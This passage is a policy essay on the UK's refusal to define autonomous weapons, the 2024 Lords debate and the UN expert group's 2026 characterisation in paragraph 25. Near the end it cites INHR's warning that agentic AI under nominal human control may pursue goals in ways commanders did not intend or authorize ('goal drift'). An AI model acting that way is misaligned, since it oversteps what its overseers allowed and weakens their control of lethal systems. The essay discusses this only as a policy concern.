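The MoD answered in February 2024 that it did "not intend to adopt an official or operative definition of AWS at this time". Its main reason was that, in its view, people debating autonomous weapons tended to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems. It called this a "threat to UK Defence interests" that came at the worst possible time, with Russia at war in Ukraine, though it accepted that the committee had no such aim.

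The critics of 2018 had no document showing that the government was using its definition to avoid regulation. The MoD has since written that it was declining to define the weapons partly because a definition might help to bring about a ban. This doesn't explain why officials chose the old wording in 2010, but it removes most of the doubt about the motive for the MoD's position in 2024.

The fear looks exaggerated. The United States has had a public definition since 2012 and has kept building and buying weapons under it. If Yusef is right that treaties rarely start from definitions, a government also gains little protection by withholding one.

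The MoD also argued that humanitarian law already prohibited the irresponsible conduct that worried the committee. That may be a reason not to want a new treaty, but it doesn't justify leaving a term undefined, since states define many things that existing law already governs.

It then rejected any suggestion that a definition could by itself show whether a weapon was lawful or justify a presumption in favour of a ban. This is correct, but the committee had not claimed otherwise. It had asked for a definition to help Britain make policy and take part in international discussions.

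The MoD had a better objection to the word "can" in the committee's first definition. It said that a definition based on what a system is able to do ignores the controls on it, and might catch a weapon that its users had prevented from acting autonomously. Moyes had given the committee the real example of sentry guns on the Korean border, which could target people by themselves but which nobody was using in that mode. A definition could deal with this by referring to the mode in which forces use the weapon. But Enemark had argued in his written evidence that unused capability matters too, because human control is worth less if an operator under pressure can give it up by flicking a switch.

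The MoD's last reason was that hostile states would use legal instruments to hold back responsible countries while building unsafe weapons themselves. Earl Attlee, a Conservative peer, gave a military example in the April debate. Both armies in Ukraine were jamming the links between drones and their operators, he said, and a country fighting for survival would have to use drones that could find and attack targets alone, unless a treaty forbade it. Yusef had answered the general argument the previous summer, saying that states do not make law expecting everyone to obey it, and that nobody can accuse Russia of breaking a rule that doesn't exist.

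Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* reported that critics thought the response merely confirmed a course the government had already chosen.

### The debate of April 2024

The Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024. Lord Lisvane gave the government's response "two cheers" and said that Britain had to adopt a definition if it wanted to be "a more serious player". Lord Browne thought that making policy without one was like making a suit for a man "whose measurements are shrouded in secrecy". He also recalled Mariarosaria Taddeo's evidence that loose terms let unscrupulous states develop autonomous weapons without calling them that. Taddeo had co-written the 2022 comparison of official definitions. Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, speaking for Labour, then in opposition, understood the worry about legal pitfalls but thought the lack of a definition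 made it harder to talk to allies and to industry. She suggested an agreed framework as an alternative.

The Earl of Minto, the defence minister who replied, did not take up that idea. He said humanitarian law already governed these weapons, so defining them would not strengthen their lawful use. He also argued that states that disregarded the law could exploit a definition in negotiations to limit research by law-abiding states. He considered the key safeguard to be human involvement throughout a weapon's life, "not a definition or document".

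He did not argue that a definition would soon be out of date, and neither had the MoD in its February reasons for refusing one. Earl Attlee revived that argument, saying he was relaxed about the MoD's reluctance because a definition might exclude unforeseen developments. This and the worry that a definition would cover useful defensive weapons are the best arguments against having one that don't depend on opposing a treaty.

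Lord Browne answered the concern that a definition would become outdated by saying that the committee would accept a provisional one, which the government could change as the technology changed. His answer is convincing. A functional definition also goes out of date slowly, because it mentions no particular technology, and the American one had already lasted more than a decade. The MoD's preferred category, "AI-enabled" weapons, was less stable. Laura Nolan, a software engineer who gave evidence alongside Enemark, warned against building policy on that term because things that had counted as AI when she was a student were now routine.

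The MoD was also willing to accept provisional answers in procurement. Cartlidge told the AI in Weapons Systems Committee on 7 September 2023 that the ministry wanted to buy equipment that was about 70% right and improve it in service, because waiting for perfection took too long (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

Revision doesn't help with defensive weapons, however, because a definition that covers Phalanx does so from the first day. But as Moyes said, a state can define a weapon as autonomous and still keep it. Nolan told the committee that Stop Killer Robots was "certainly not asking anybody to get rid of their missile defence", and Lord Hamilton replied that his next question was now pointless.

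The government's remaining argument for having no definition is diplomatic. A definition is easy to revise at home, but narrowing it looks like evasion once other states have quoted it in negotiations, so a government that opposes a treaty has some reason not to adopt one. But this argument concerns the government's flexibility in treaty talks and does not help Parliament judge what the MoD may build.

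By 2024 the critics' complaint had changed. In 2018 Article 36 had mocked the definition for setting the bar at "unicorns on rainbows". In 2024 Lord Clement-Jones objected that the lack of any definition allowed the government to assert that it neither had nor intended to develop fully autonomous weapons. Minto made that assertion a few minutes later, in the same speech in which he declined to define them. Under the 2017 doctrine, MPs could at least check what the pledge excluded and find that no existing weapon was covered, but by 2024 they had no definition to check. The Defence AI Strategy contains a five-step scale of autonomy, but none of the steps is called "fully autonomous". The scale runs from "human operated" to "highly autonomous", where a system makes independent decisions within goals that people have set.

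## The UN text of 2026 and the UK position now

British ministers had long justified keeping their own definition, and later having none, by pointing out that the GGE had not agreed on one. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted by consensus a report on its work since 2024 (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3). Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and other technology "operating together". Together they must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari called the report a significant breakthrough but its wording only a "mixed success", because it left key questions open.

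### What paragraph 25 covers

Under the British doctrine of 2011 and 2017, a weapon counted as autonomous only if it understood what its commander wanted. The characterisation in paragraph 25 does not have this requirement. Chile pointed out on 31 August that it also isn't limited to systems that use AI, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks.

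The weapon must be able to perform all three functions, so the text is slightly narrower than the American directive, which mentions only selecting and engaging. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had put "identify" back into the draft by 18 December 2025, the date of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) reports that some observers worried this would let weapons fall outside the definition. Norway called accepting the word a big concession.

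Under sub-paragraph (a), a weapon stays within the characterisation even if a human has designed or programmed it, or determined a set of potential targets. That rules out Alistair Burt's 2013 answer that setting the parameters was the human element, at least where the parameters only describe a kind of target.

A weapon falls outside the characterisation if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets". The ICRC feared that "group" could mean tanks in general, which would exclude from the characterisation a weapon that chose which tank to hit. Shortly before the adoption, the chair answered that a group means something like a particular formation that the attackers have identified, not a category within which the system makes its own choice, according to the United Nations transcript of the final day. Norway had offered a similar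 example, a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a certain road. The radar-hunting drone is therefore a lethal autonomous weapon system, because its operators choose only a type of radar and the drone selects which one to destroy, killing anyone inside.

The delegations argued longest about lethality. Russia, India, Israel and others wanted it in the opening clause, while Panama asked how the text would treat a weapon that took off a civilian's limb. Under the compromise, sub-paragraph (b) keeps a lethal system within the characterisation even when a particular use only injures people or destroys objects. The chair also recorded that the words "is capable of" govern everything after them, including the manner of engagement, so the purpose a system was designed for makes no difference. China had asked to limit the text to systems designed primarily to kill people, and the chair had replied with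 the example of the German 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which also proved very effective against tanks.

On that reading, Phalanx is probably covered too. It mostly fires at missiles, but it can also shoot down crewed aircraft and so can kill people. Czechia had warned against including missile defences, but Norway saw no harm in it, because classifying a weapon as autonomous doesn't ban it.

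### How loosely the parts may be joined

Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components. Sari explains that this wording suggested a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to operate. A military weather station may send useful data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without that data, so the station would not have counted as part of the system.

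The chair replaced the phrase with "operating together" and said it meant the same thing. Sari doubts this, because engineers integrate a launcher and a missile deliberately, while components can operate together much more loosely. In a military network, one sensor may spot a target, a program elsewhere may confirm it and whichever weapon is nearest may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Nobody could then list in advance what belongs to the autonomous weapon. Because the text depends on capability, a sensor might count as part of the weapon simply because it could contribute to an attack. States might then have to conduct a weapon review for equipment that is not a weapon, and Sari finds it unclear whether they intended that.

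The British delegation preferred the new phrase, saying that "functionally integrated" had no understood meaning. Britain may nonetheless be among the first states to run into Sari's problem. The Strategic Defence Review, which the Labour government published in June 2025, called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027, a network linking sensors, the people and software that make decisions, and weapons. If a person approves each specific target, attacks through such a network fall outside paragraph 25. If the network can also complete an attack without that approval, that capability could bring the whole network within paragraph 25, and someone would have to decide where the weapon system ends. The old British definition didn't help with this either, because it was written for a single machine with a mind something like a pilot's.

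### What Britain asked for in Geneva

British diplomats tried to improve the text rather than block it. On the afternoon of 31 August, the chair circulated a draft that dropped the word "can". According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, Britain asked for the word to be restored. The delegation argued that without it, the opening clause left no room for sub-paragraph (b), under which a lethal system may be used without killing anyone. Russia had made the same request a few minutes earlier. Germany, Norway and Canada backed the British wording the next day, and the adopted text uses "capable of", which has the same effect.

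This is awkward for the MoD, which in February 2024 objected to the same word in the Lords committee's definition because it ignored the controls on a weapon. The two positions do not flatly contradict each other, since in 2024 the ministry was refusing a definition for British policy, while in 2026 its diplomats were helping to describe the subject of a negotiation. But both texts have the same technical problem, and Britain evidently decided it could accept it in the second.

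Britain took more care over weapons already in service. Brazil had raised the case of a loitering munition, a weapon that circles while it waits for a target. In Brazil's example, operators send the weapon after one specific target, but it then searches for hours or days while conditions on the ground change. To address this, the chair's draft excluded a weapon only if its users had determined both the target and "the moment of engagement". The British delegation replied that nobody fixes the exact moment for mines, loitering munitions or many guided weapons. It proposed "circumstances of engagement" instead, to avoid drawing in "the sorts of munitions that we already see in use".

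I don't think the record gives much support to the criticism one could make here, that Britain was again drawing the line to exclude weapons it already owns. Singapore and China made the same practical objection. Norway said Britain had explained the difficulty well, even though Norway wanted the broadest possible text, according to the United Nations transcript of 1 September. Singapore thought even "circumstances" required too much, because a commander can anticipate the conditions of an attack but can't determine them.

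Britain told the meeting that "it is not the system that exercises judgment, it is the human", and favoured the phrase "control and human judgment". Most states in the group wanted to require "meaningful human control" at all times, but the United States and others would not accept this, according to *What to Watch for at This Week’s Pivotal International Meeting*, a Just Security article by a former American delegate.

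The UK takes the same approach at home as in Geneva. In November 2024 the MoD published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which sets out how its teams should put the 2022 AI policy into practice. It continues the approach of governing how people develop and use AI without first defining a class of weapons. The ministry argues that people are responsible whatever the machine is called. Critics can answer that outsiders need an agreed class of weapons before they can check whether people exercise enough control over them.

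### What is left of the old argument

The government could fairly point out that paragraph 25 is not a binding definition. Pakistan called it "a characterization, not a definition", and the chair repeatedly called it a working characterisation. Sub-paragraph (c) leaves states free to revise it and to include or exclude particular weapons later. The GGE's conclusions are agreed but have no legal force, as Just Security explains, although they can contribute to a later treaty or, with enough state practice, to customary law. Consensus on the wording also doesn't show that delegations liked it, since the chair asked only whether they could "live with" it.

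Some states added conditions. Turkey stated for the record that the text created no new obligations and that its references to control did not require constant human control over a weapon. Britain added no conditions when it first responded to the revised report on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, it praised a "clearer and more concise text" and said it expected lawyers and engineers to keep discussing the principles elsewhere.

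None of this supports the argument ministers used, which was that there was "no common standard against which to align". They did not say that they were waiting for a treaty. There is now a provisional common standard, and Britain took part in the consensus on it. Ministers could use paragraph 25 as the kind of provisional definition that Lord Browne suggested in 2024. The lack of agreement at the UN is still a reason to have no final legal definition, but it no longer justifies going without a working one.

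The new text does not affect the MoD's main reason from 2024, that a definition might become the starting point for a ban, because that reason never depended on the GGE. Campaigners did treat the text as a starting point. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the report as incomplete but sufficient for launching negotiations on a new law. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted the governments willing to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. A joint statement to that effect, which Brazil read out on 31 August, listed 39 member states, including France, Germany and Italy but not Britain.

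Still, the ministry's fear looks less justified after the CCW Review Conference of 16 to 20 November. States there agreed to two more years of work on an instrument and left its legal force undecided. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, had weakened the agreement. Both countries had joined the consensus on paragraph 25 eleven weeks earlier. Accepting a description of these weapons did not stop them from resisting binding rules, and it need not stop Britain.

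States that want a treaty could move to the General Assembly, where no single country can block a majority. The Assembly has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, and Britain voted for the first. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that international law applies to these weapons. Voting for such a text commits a government to very little on definitions. In the autumn of 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reported wide support for the latest resolution. Far fewer states support opening treaty negotiations.

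### Whether today's AI meets the 2017 test

In 2017 the MoD thought fully autonomous weapons were unlikely "for many years, if at all". Since then, AI agents have appeared that take a broadly stated goal, plan the steps, use tools and work for long periods without further instruction. Whether they meet the old definition has to be inferred from its wording, and depends heavily on what "understanding" means.

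Most of the definition now looks achievable. An AI agent asked to repair a failing program will look for the cause, choose among several fixes and often deal with problems that weren't in the request. This resembles what the doctrine required of a machine given "higher-level intent and direction". The agent chooses its course of action without depending on a human, though a human may be watching, and its individual actions are hard to predict. Anyone who judges understanding by what a system does with an instruction could reasonably say that such an agent understands its instructions, at least when it works on software.

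The 2011 note set a harder test. It required the same situational understanding as a human and said such systems would, in effect, be self-aware. Carrying out a long task from a stated goal doesn't establish either. A program's files are also far more orderly than a battlefield, where evidence is partial and an enemy is trying to deceive. An agent might work very well with those files and still not notice that the radar it is about to destroy is on a hospital roof, or see why that matters. A reader who had only the 2017 text, which omits the remark about self-awareness, could reach a different answer.

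INHR, a non-governmental organisation that runs expert dialogues on military AI, told the GGE that an agentic system may remain nominally under human control while pursuing its objectives in ways the commander "did not intend, anticipate, or authorize". It recommended safeguards against "goal drift". Such a system would have acted on an instruction without understanding its purpose, so it would not count as autonomous under the version of the definition that the Foreign Office gave the UN in 2016, which required a machine to understand why its commander wanted something. It might also not meet the doctrine's expectation that an autonomous system's overall activity would be predictable.

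So the agents of 2026 arguably meet the wording of the 2017 definition in some kinds of work, but have not been shown to meet the 2011 explanation of it. The ministry's forecasting was reasonably good, since the range it reported in 2011 for the arrival of real artificial intelligence ends in 2026. But the government had stopped using the definition by 2021, before anyone had to decide whether a drone flown by such an agent would break the pledge. Paragraph 25 doesn't require anyone to settle what the agent understands. It covers the drone if the drone can find, choose and attack its own targets with lethal results, and it also covers the much simpler drone with a list of radar signals.
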